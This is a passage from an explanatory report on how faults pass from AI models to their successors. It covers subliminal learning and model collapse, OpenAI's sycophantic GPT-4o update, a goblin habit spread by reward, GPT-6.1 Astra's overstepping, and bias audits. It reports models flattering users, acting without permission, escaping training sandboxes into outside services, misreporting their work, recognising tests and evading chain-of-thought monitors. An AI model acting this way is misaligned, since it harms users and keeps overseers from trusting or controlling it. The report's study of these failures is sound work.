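Preferences can therefore pass between models with different starting weights, data and architecture, but usually much more weakly. The medians overstate transfer in the weaker rows because they leave out runs in which the student failed to beat every control. The strongest results for Pythia often came after long training that made the students worse at ordinary language. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights, so LoRA isn't essential.

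Differences in design probably explain why earlier studies found so little transfer between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of combinations and tested whether transfer ever happened more often than chance, while the earlier studies mostly looked for a clear change under one or a few settings. Tang and colleagues also measured probabilities directly. A rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as transfer on that measure but would be hard to notice in a chatbot's replies about its favourite animal.

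The models differed too. Tang and colleagues used base models, which have had no post-training, and their teachers had learned a preference through fine-tuning rather than from a prompt. In Pythia, much of the signal was in how often the teacher wrote each number. New sequences with the same frequencies but no other pattern kept 40% to 92% of the effect, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect, which suggests that those models depended more on the order. A signal based only on frequencies may be easier for an unrelated model to learn, though nobody has shown that this explains the transfer.

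In another set of experiments, the students wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from the other model's teacher than from a teacher fine-tuned from its own base model. This transfer is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because a teacher that preferred bears could still give "bear" a higher probability than usual, even though the researchers had removed animals from the text. When they left animal names out of the calculation, almost none of the preference passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

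These results don't contradict the theorem, which covers only pairs of models that start with the same weights. Blank and colleagues' explanation also allows for weak transfer, since two models' peculiarities could partly overlap. But the stronger claim that a developer can rule out subliminal learning by choosing an unrelated teacher now looks wrong.

A failed transfer doesn't show that the data are safe either. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that best explained a set of number sequences. Their method, SALVE, recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, and could do so even with data that had produced no preference in a student. When the researchers changed how they trained those students, for example by updating only the weights that represent individual words, the preference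 appeared.

These findings apply most directly to small models with simple preferences. Apart from the GPT-4.1 results, nearly all of the experiments used models with between 160 million and 8 billion weights, usually with one teacher supplying all the training data. A company would normally mix data from many sources, which could weaken any one teacher's influence. Larger models might be more susceptible or less. None of these studies tested a fault like Heron's, so they don't show how often a confusion over spoons would pass through unrelated data.

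### What repeated training on synthetic data loses

The experiments so far involved one teacher and one student. If companies keep training models on text from earlier models, small losses can build up over several generations.

In a 2024 paper in Nature, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a new training set. They fine-tuned the next model on that set and repeated the process. The text got worse with each round. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and later the output narrows and bears little resemblance to the original.

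Rare content can disappear by chance when each model learns from documents written by the previous one. Suppose that one document in a set of 10,000 mentions an unusual side effect of a drug. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 10,000 new documents. On average one will mention the side effect, but there is a 37% chance that none will, in which case the next model never learns about it and can't pass it on. If the process continues, the chance that all mentions of the side effect have vanished is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A rare gene can disappear from a small population in the same way, even if it is useful.

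Real data can prevent most of this. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original articles in every round, the model deteriorated much less. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out that replacing all the old data in each round is an unusual thing to do. They compared it with adding the new synthetic data to everything collected before. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, the error after any number of rounds is at most

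1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error after one round. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed a similar pattern.

A drawback of accumulation is that the training set grows every round. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues later tested a compromise in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool. Errors rose more than with the whole pool, but far less than with replacement.

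Collapse is therefore a poor prediction for companies that keep their original data and choose their synthetic data carefully. But keeping real data mainly protects against forgetting. If Heron wrote a thousand answers with the wrong spoon, the training set would still contain those answers alongside the original medical articles.

### Three routes of inheritance and how to block them

A successor can inherit a fault through the old model's weights or outputs, or through training data and rewards that the developer reuses. A fix that blocks one of these routes can leave the others open.

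If Heron 2 starts from Heron's weights, it inherits the fault, along with anything that an earlier repair only suppressed. The company can avoid this by starting from weights that predate the fault, as Pioneer Agent does when it restarts from a base model. If the fault arose in pretraining, the company needs a new base model. Cleaning the fine-tuning data isn't a reliable remedy, because the cleaned data may contain no examples that contradict what Heron 2's weights already produce.

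If Heron 2 starts from fresh weights but trains on answers that Heron wrote, filtering out wrong doses will stop the obvious errors but may not stop a trait hidden in unrelated answers. Using text from people, or from a teacher without the fault, prevents that fault from passing through the training data. Choosing a student from an unrelated family should weaken hidden transfer, but it doesn't stop the student from copying wrong answers, as the phone upgrades showed. The company could also search the data with a tool like SALVE. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a hidden trait from the changes in the student's weights, which could help a company that no longer has the data.

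Heron 2 could also have the fault without inheriting it from Heron. Both models might have learned it from the same badly scanned pharmacy leaflets, or from a reward signal that favoured confident answers over careful ones. Fresh weights and a different architecture wouldn't help, because Heron 2 would still learn the mistake from the same source. The company would have to correct the leaflets or the reward.

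A trait may pass between models by more than one route at once, as may have happened when goblin metaphors spread among OpenAI's models. People outside a company can seldom tell which routes were involved, because they usually don't know which weights, synthetic data or reward signals its successive models share.

The company can find out which routes pass the fault to the successor by training small trial versions of it. It can block all three routes first, check that the fault is gone, and then reopen them one at a time. This works better than blocking one route in each trial. If the old weights and the old answers are each enough to pass on the fault, it will appear in every one of those trials, and the company might wrongly conclude that none of the routes matters.

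## Case reports: how OpenAI handled three flawed models

Outsiders usually depend on a company's own account of how a fault got into a model and how its engineers responded. OpenAI has at least partly explained three faults. A GPT-4o update flattered users, several models kept mentioning goblins, and GPT-6.1 Astra did things it had no permission to do. The company caught these faults at very different stages, which largely determined how it could correct them.

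### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was far too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was serious because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

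OpenAI wanted the update to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. It thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial did harm in combination by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If feedback has a share w of the total weight, the honest answer scores 8 − 3w overall and the flattering one 6 + 3w, so the honest answer scores higher as long as w is below a third.

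Now suppose feedback starts with no weight, and three teams each propose a change that adds 12 percentage points to its weight. The honest answer outscores the flattering one by 7.64 to 6.36 with one change and by 7.28 to 6.72 with two. With all three, feedback has 36% of the weight and the flattering answer wins by 7.08 to 6.92. Training would then make flattery more likely, even though each team had tested its own change and found nothing wrong.

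OpenAI also tests the combined model before release, so it had a chance to catch the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of this kind of flattery, usually called sycophancy, for a while, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

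The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because both it and the new reward measured whether people liked the answers. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well on both.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, an external repair that it hoped would quickly reduce the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o. It took a day over the rollback to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The faulty weights were out of ChatGPT about five days after the first users received them.

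A developer can roll back a model without knowing what went wrong, as long as it knows that the previous version behaved better. OpenAI was still investigating the problem when it restored the old weights, and the explanation it published a few days later was only an "early assessment". The previous version may have had the same fault, and OpenAI said it would keep changing its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

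OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process for later models. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good.

### The other versions of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed the flattering update by the end of April 2025 but kept other versions of GPT-4o in service for much longer. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after some Plus and Pro subscribers complained. They wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

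This first withdrawal was a replacement, but OpenAI didn't present it as a correction of the April fault, which the rollback had already dealt with. Some users still wanted the old personality back, which shows a difficulty with replacement. Warmth can also be hard to separate from flattery, so a person who misses a model that always encouraged them may be missing some of the behaviour its developer was trying to reduce.

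OpenAI (2026) says these complaints directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. So OpenAI deliberately tried to carry over a trait that users liked. On January 29, 2026, it announced that these improvements were in place and that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

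If ChatGPT still had only the 500 million weekly users it had in April 2025, 0.1% of them would be half a million people. This is only a rough estimate of how many people lost a model they had chosen, because the percentage refers to daily use.

The removal took place in stages. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular jobs, until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI moved old conversations to newer models, so a person who reopened a chat would get replies from a different model. ChatGPT's voice and image features didn't change, so base models similar to GPT-4o's remained in use.

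The January announcement made no changes to GPT-4o in the API. But OpenAI had already told API customers in November that it would shut down "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that pointed to the version used in ChatGPT, and it did so on February 17.

The dated snapshots of GPT-4o lasted longer. In early August 2026, nearly six months after ordinary ChatGPT users had lost the model, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the original May 2024 snapshot and gave no shutdown date for the later text snapshots.

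This does not mean that the flattering update survived in the API. The May 2024 snapshot is almost a year older than the update, and OpenAI's rollback applied to the version in ChatGPT.

### How a taste for goblins spread

After the April update, OpenAI planned to let people choose among several default personalities, a feature it might well have built anyway. Training the model to have the personalities it later offered caused another fault, which took months to trace to the one called Nerdy.

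The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors asked for those words to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words could still have been rare after these increases, and OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming at the time.

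Staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Part of the reason was the personality's system prompt, with its instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension". But the prompt didn't mention goblins, and it didn't explain why they had become more common with successive models.

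To find out, OpenAI looked at answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its AI coding tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

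The 76.2% measures how consistently the reward favoured creatures, but not by how much. Even a slight preference can matter, because training applies it repeatedly. Suppose a model mentions a goblin in one answer out of 1,000, and each round of training raises the odds of a goblin by 5%. After 50 rounds, the odds are about 11 times higher (1.05⁵⁰), and goblins appear in about one answer out of 88. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as goblins turn up slightly more often in the answers that score well.

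The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But when OpenAI tracked the two words through training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, it found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though from a much lower level without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

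OpenAI's explanation is probably right, but the tracking alone doesn't rule out some other change in training that made goblins more common everywhere. A second training run with the Nerdy reward switched off would have been a stronger test, but an expensive one for a verbal tic. Even without that test, the reward audit makes OpenAI's explanation much more plausible than a coincidence.

OpenAI also described how the habit could reinforce itself. The model mentioned goblins more often because some answers that mentioned them earned high rewards. OpenAI then used model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the next model more likely to mention them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The investigation also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, though most uses of "frog"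 were legitimate.

In laboratory experiments, preferences have passed from one model to another hidden in numbers. Reused answers are a much simpler route, because anyone could have searched the text for goblins. But finding the examples doesn't show how much they contributed to the habit, which may also have come from a reward signal or from weights GPT-5.5 shared with earlier models.

### Correcting the goblins

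OpenAI's first correction was to withdraw the Nerdy personality in mid-March. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell after this external repair. Going by the earlier figures, the withdrawal could have removed at most about two thirds of the mentions in ChatGPT, because the rest came from responses that didn't use that personality.

OpenAI then removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These changes could help only models trained afterwards, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 made the fault worse. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when GPT-5.4 wasn't using that personality.

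Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI responded with another external repair, an instruction in Codex to keep the creatures out. It also published a short command for people who liked the goblins. The command copies Codex's instructions, deletes the lines that mention goblins and starts Codex with the edited copy. The command was partly a joke, but it shows that the habit was still in the weights and that a user could undo the repair in seconds.

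OpenAI could have tried to remove the habit from GPT-5.5 by fine-tuning the model again or redoing its post-training. An instruction was probably the sensible choice for a few unwanted mentions of goblins, since it was easy to add and carried little risk of damaging anything else. That choice would be harder to defend if the model had learned to write "tablespoon" for "teaspoon", since API customers wouldn't get an instruction added only in Codex.

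OpenAI retired the older models with the habit gradually. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, but kept the chat version, "gpt-5.1-chat-latest", in the API until July 23. It had recommended this version to customers who were losing "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February. Customers who switched moved to the generation in which OpenAI first measured the rise in mentions of goblins, and had to move again five months later.

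OpenAI's figures show how the habit reached GPT-5.5, but not whether the changes to training kept it out of later models. OpenAI published its account on April 29, 2026, more than two months before it began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, so the figures end with GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found the cause.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a fault caught before release

OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use the model. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came out on September 3, 2026. OpenAI explained in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It matters a great deal whether a model with such abilities keeps to its assigned task.

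On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Its reports to users about its work also fell short, and in some tests they didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

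Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking the user's permission, and used external tools when this was unsafe. At the same time, the model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes as stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope.

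Suppose a user asks an agent to update a sales report, but the agent lacks access to one of the files. A lazy agent gives up or leaves out the missing figures. An overeager one finds a colleague's password in an old email and logs in with it. The user would want the agent to say what was missing and ask for access. If a reward counts only finished reports, the overeager agent scores best, and training will favour its behaviour. Overeagerness could also arise in other ways, and OpenAI said it still had to find the cause in GPT-6.1 Astra.

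OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had received the faulty weights, so the decision was neither an external repair nor a rollback. Customers kept using GPT-6 Astra and had to wait for any improvements in the newer model. After the flattering update, OpenAI had promised to let problems like deception block a launch, and in this case it did.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI intended to use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. Reusing the base model makes sense if the fault came from post-training rather than pretraining. But it is unclear from the reports whether the new training would start from the base model or from GPT-6.1 Astra's own weights. Starting from Astra's weights might only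 suppress the fault.

Withholding a model from release doesn't prevent harm it does during training or testing. On September 20, a different OpenAI model got around network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Engadget lists other cases in which OpenAI's agents left their test environments and broke into outside services, including Hugging Face.

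### GPT-6.2 Astra and the fault that partly remained

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 50 days after the news about GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable systems in the meantime, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This correction to the training environment limits what a model can do outside its task, but does not reduce its tendency to try.

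OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its account of the new model's safety tests, on the same day. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes it at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the summary he quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, including tests of long tasks, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

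This resembles one of the problems Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't been open enough about what it had done. GPT-6.2 may have inherited the problem through a shared base model, or the same rewards may have produced it again. It could also have arisen separately, since almost any training that favours finished work might teach a model to play down what went wrong. The summary compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model that customers had received, rather than with GPT-6.1, so we can't tell from it how much of GPT-6.1's fault OpenAI had removed.

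The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is useful to customers, who want to know whether an upgrade will behave worse than the model they have. For someone studying inheritance, the scores of the unreleased model would be more informative. If GPT-6.1 had left out obstacles in 30% of its reports and GPT-6.2 did so in 12%, OpenAI would have corrected much of the fault, even if GPT-6 did so in only 8%. (These percentages are invented.)

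Other results make the scores harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading people who monitored its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could get the same score as one that behaves well all the time. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. That seems too strong as a general rule, since developers can also improve their tests, but his concern is a good reason not to treat equal scores as proof of equal behaviour.

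The system card also describes how a model's faults could affect later models even when no weights or answers are copied. OpenAI warns that a model doing AI research could change test results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. If nobody noticed, the company might base its next model on the bad research. A habit of leaving out obstacles would be a particular problem in this work, because an assistant that doesn't report that half of a safety test failed to run could make the next model seem safer than it is, even if that model never picks up the habit.

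### Speed, reach and inheritance in the three cases

The time OpenAI took to correct these models depended more on whether it had a better replacement and how soon it recognised the fault than on how fast it could change a system.

| Fault | When users first met it | First reduction | Faulty weights out of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in the April GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | Three days later, through a new system prompt | About five days later, through a rollback |
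| Goblin metaphors | November 2025, perhaps earlier | About four months later, when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality | Not by the end of April 2026, when GPT-5.5 had the habit |
| Overstepping and misreporting by GPT-6.1 Astra | Never, because OpenAI didn't release the model | Before release | Never in ChatGPT |

OpenAI could have written its instruction about goblins in November as easily as in April. It took longer to act because the habit seemed unimportant at first and grew gradually, whereas the flattery was obvious within a weekend. A rollback would have been a poor remedy for the goblins, because removing a few odd metaphors that way would have meant giving up several generations of other improvements.

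If OpenAI had traced the cause in November, it might have kept the habit out of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. This is easier to say in hindsight, since we now know which small oddity grew. A company that investigated every word whose use had doubled would spend most of its time on false alarms, but it could count such words with little effort and compare the counts from one model to the next. OpenAI says its investigation produced new tools for auditing how models behave.

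OpenAI hosted all three models, which made them easier to correct, so these cases are little evidence of how well faults in downloaded models can be fixed. The rollback reached everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT, whether or not they had noticed the flattery, and OpenAI could withdraw the Nerdy personality without anyone's cooperation.

The goblins are the clearest case of inheritance, because OpenAI found the words in the successor model's training data and then in its answers. They were also unusually easy to track, because a program can count mentions of goblins. Flattery and misleading reports are harder to count, since whether a compliment is flattery, for example, depends on whether the person deserved it. Such faults could pass between models in the same way and be much harder to notice.

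The explanations come almost entirely from OpenAI. It has the training data and the reward signals, so it is best placed to find a cause, but outsiders can't repeat its analysis. It also has reasons to choose its words carefully, especially when a fault has harmed people or delayed a product. The news stories about GPT-6.1 Astra add little independent support, since they mostly repeat what Jain told The Wall Street Journal. Some details in OpenAI's accounts, such as its decision to overrule its own testers, are more believable because they embarrass the company.

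The three cases are also a poor guide to how often each kind of correction works. We know about the flattery because it annoyed many people at once, about the goblins because they were funny, and about GPT-6.1 Astra because the cancelled launch made the news. OpenAI may have repaired many other faults that never attracted attention, and some may still be in its models because neither users nor staff have noticed them.

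## Audits that compare models with their successors

Outsiders rarely see how a company corrected a model, but they can give the old model and its successor the same test. The results can show whether a fault remains, but usually not whether the company tried to remove it. Outsiders can therefore easily mistake a fault the company ignored for one it tried and failed to fix, or credit a deliberate repair for an improvement that came from general progress.

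### A preference for famous universities

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models to act as venture capitalists and consider a pitch from a start-up with an AI tool for learning languages, a working prototype and some early users. Each model had to answer in one line whether it would invest and, if so, how many euros.

Facchini varied only the founder, pairing each of 36 names with each of six universities. The names came from six ethnic or national groups, and half were women's. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua counted as elite, while the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology did not. Each model received all 216 combinations 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per run.

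The audit began with four models in September 2025. A year later, Facchini tested their four successors, along with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-4.1, the only one of the original four still available in the same way. A third round in October 2026 repeated the test with a newer Gemini model and added five pitches, from bookkeeping software to second-hand children's clothes. The audit took 248,400 calls over 13 months.

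In all 16 runs on the language-learning pitch, founders from elite universities received more money on average than other founders. In the October round, the preference appeared in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch and was statistically clear in 33. The three combinations where it was not statistically clear all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some models hand out much larger sums than others, so Facchini compared them using Cohen's d. This measure divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the amounts:

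d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation.

On September 14, 2026, GPT-4.1 gave elite founders an average of 12,966 euros more than other founders. The standard deviation of its amounts was about 35,000 euros, so the effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.37. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Original and successor | Time between tests | Cohen's d | Gap in euros |
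|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Same day | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash | One year | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One year | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral Large, 2024 and 2025 versions | One year | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

Mistral's d, the gap divided by the standard deviation of the amounts, more than doubled although the gap in euros shrank slightly. This happened because the standard deviation fell from 106,000 euros with the old model to 39,000 with the new one. A founder from Sussex lost no more money with the new model, but the university accounted for more of the variation in offers.

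The OpenAI models had almost the same d, but the gap in euros nearly doubled because GPT-5.6 Sol's amounts were more spread out. An auditor who reported only d would conclude that OpenAI's preference had stayed the same and Mistral's had grown, whereas the gap in euros alone would suggest that OpenAI's had grown and Mistral's had shrunk slightly.

DeepSeek's preference grew on both measures and changed form. The old model funded elite founders about 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave the elite founders it funded 30,435 euros more. The new model funded elite founders 33 points more often (roughly 91% of the time against 57%), but gave those it funded only 9,403 euros more. An auditor who looked only at the size of the investments would have reported a big improvement. DeepSeek's was the only change in the elite preference between an original and its successor that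 passed Facchini's strictest statistical test.

### How far the audit supports a verdict

Three of the four comparisons mix the change of model with a year of elapsed time. By September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired their original models, and the hosting service that Facchini used no longer offered DeepSeek's. The year may matter, because GPT-4.1's d fell from 0.47 to 0.37 over that time, even though Facchini used the same dated snapshot and the same prompts. That fall could be chance, but the model's preferences for universities, sexes and origins, taken together, changed more than chance would explain. DeepSeek published the weights of V3.1, so someone could still run both of its models on the same day.

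A same-day test can also mislead. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed about twice as biased as GPT-4.1, measured in euros. Five weeks later, in October, its gap was about 12,000 euros, slightly smaller than GPT-4.1's, and its d was only 0.17. GPT-4.1's d reached 0.2 on all six pitches in October and GPT-5.6 Sol's on only two, so one could argue that OpenAI's newer model was better.

Claude Fable 5.1 moved the other way between the two rounds, from 0.71 to 0.88. Facchini retested each model only once, which isn't enough to tell whether the companies had changed something or the models vary this much from run to run.

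The audit is a preprint by a single author, Facchini, who worked out the theory and most of the hypotheses after seeing the data from the first two rounds. Claude models helped draft the text and write the analysis scripts. Facchini discloses all this and has deposited the raw records, so others can check the calculations.

The results are good evidence that the preference persisted, but not that a fix failed, because nothing shows that any of the five companies tried to remove it. The companies may not regard it as a fault. Facchini doesn't call it unfair, and notes that a preference for elite degrees might be economically justified. The models also favoured female founders in all 16 runs, and Facchini leaves open whether companies adjust such preferences on purpose.

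According to Facchini, language models prefer elite universities because they learn from similar records of past investors, who typically rewarded an elite education. This would explain why models from five companies behave alike, but the audit didn't test it. If Facchini is right, a new model could learn the preference from those records without any weights or answers from an older model.

### OpenAI's scores for beneficial traits

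Other comparisons suggest that newer models are better in some ways. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) scored OpenAI's own models on what the company calls beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote the test conversations, each with a list of what a good answer should do. In one, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a trial that the assistant cited earlier. A good answer withdraws the claim and doesn't invent another source.

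Average scores rose from o3 (released April 2025) to GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025), and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking (April 2026). Jagadeesh and colleagues call the improvements substantial, though recent models were still relatively weak at accepting correction and explaining their own reasoning.

OpenAI designed this test itself, and a rising average doesn't show why it rose. A newer model may know more, which would make it more truthful even if nobody had corrected a particular fault. An average can also rise while one fault gets worse. GPT-5.5 scored higher than its predecessors on these traits, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

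The same paper describes an experiment with better controls. The team trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. For one model, they replaced 5% of the ordinary reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded the beneficial traits. That model scored 0.607 on the traits, compared with 0.406 for the other. It also did better on 44 of 53 other tests, 30 of them by a statistically clear margin, and clearly worse on three. As a side effect, it refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the other model.

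The team then trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. It showed no clear improvement on any of ten representative tests, so the gains seem to have come from the rewards rather than the conversations. Another version added only conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. Correcting a model's behavior may therefore help in situations very different from the training examples, unlike RESCUE's medical repairs, which barely helped with new questions.

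There is also some evidence that such a correction can survive further training. Jagadeesh and colleagues took a model that had received the trait training and fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had had no reinforcement learning. This would matter if a developer built the next model from the corrected weights. But the comparison doesn't separate the trait training from reinforcement learning in general, which might have had the same effect.

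### Problems with no solution

A narrower test gave less stable results. For *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 mechanics problems, each with a valid and an impossible version. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. Its left end should lift by 3.49 millimetres, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading that puts it 2.84 millimetres lower. The prompt didn't warn that a problem might be faulty, though the model could mark its answer "cannot solve" instead of "solved".

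At first, the newer models did far better. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 of the 30 impossible problems and Opus 4.8 rejected 7, while Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28 and Sonnet 5 rejected 3. About a day later, Yang and Wang began testing the same four models again. This time Opus 5 rejected 12 and Opus 4.8 rejected 9, so most of the gap between them had disappeared.

The gap between the Sonnet models appeared again in the second test, but on less evidence, because a usage limit cut the test short and left only 10 of the 21 problem pairs planned for the main comparison. Sonnet 5.5 rejected nine impossible problems that Sonnet 5 did not, and the reverse never happened, though Sonnet 5 failed to reply to three of the ten. Yang and Wang had also chosen types of problem on which Sonnet 5 did badly, which tends to make its successor look better.

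Yang and Wang can't rule out that Anthropic changed Opus 5 between the two tests, although its reported name and the prompts stayed the same. The number of problems Opus 5 rejects may also vary more than its three earlier runs suggested, when it rejected 23, 26 and 29.

Changing the answer form made a bigger difference than changing the model. Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. This change is a kind of external repair. With the new form, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems instead of 9, which was more than Opus 5 had rejected with the original form. But Opus 4.8 also solved fewer valid problems, 19 instead of 24. Opus 5 solved all 30 valid problems and rejected all 30 impossible ones with the new form, so it was still better overall.

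Some of the missed rejections were less serious than the scores suggest. In their first tests, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. In 11 of these cases, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and still marked the original "solved". An engineer reading the answer would see the warning, but a program that read only the final status would miss it.

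### Official corrections that never reached the training data

A successor can also repeat an error because it learns from the same uncorrected text. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched public training datasets for errors that official bodies had already corrected. Gracia wrote down the methods and predictions before each step and reported six failed checks and several wrong predictions along with the results.

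The European Union corrects its laws in separate notices and leaves the original publication unchanged. EurlexResources, a dataset of EU law, still contained 1,989 of the 2,082 errors that Gracia could test (95.5%). For example, the French text of a 2002 directive requires records to be kept for "at least one year", but the correction changes this to two years. Gracia classed 46 of 100 randomly drawn errors as serious, or 20 if changes to the scope of a rule, the most debatable category, are excluded.

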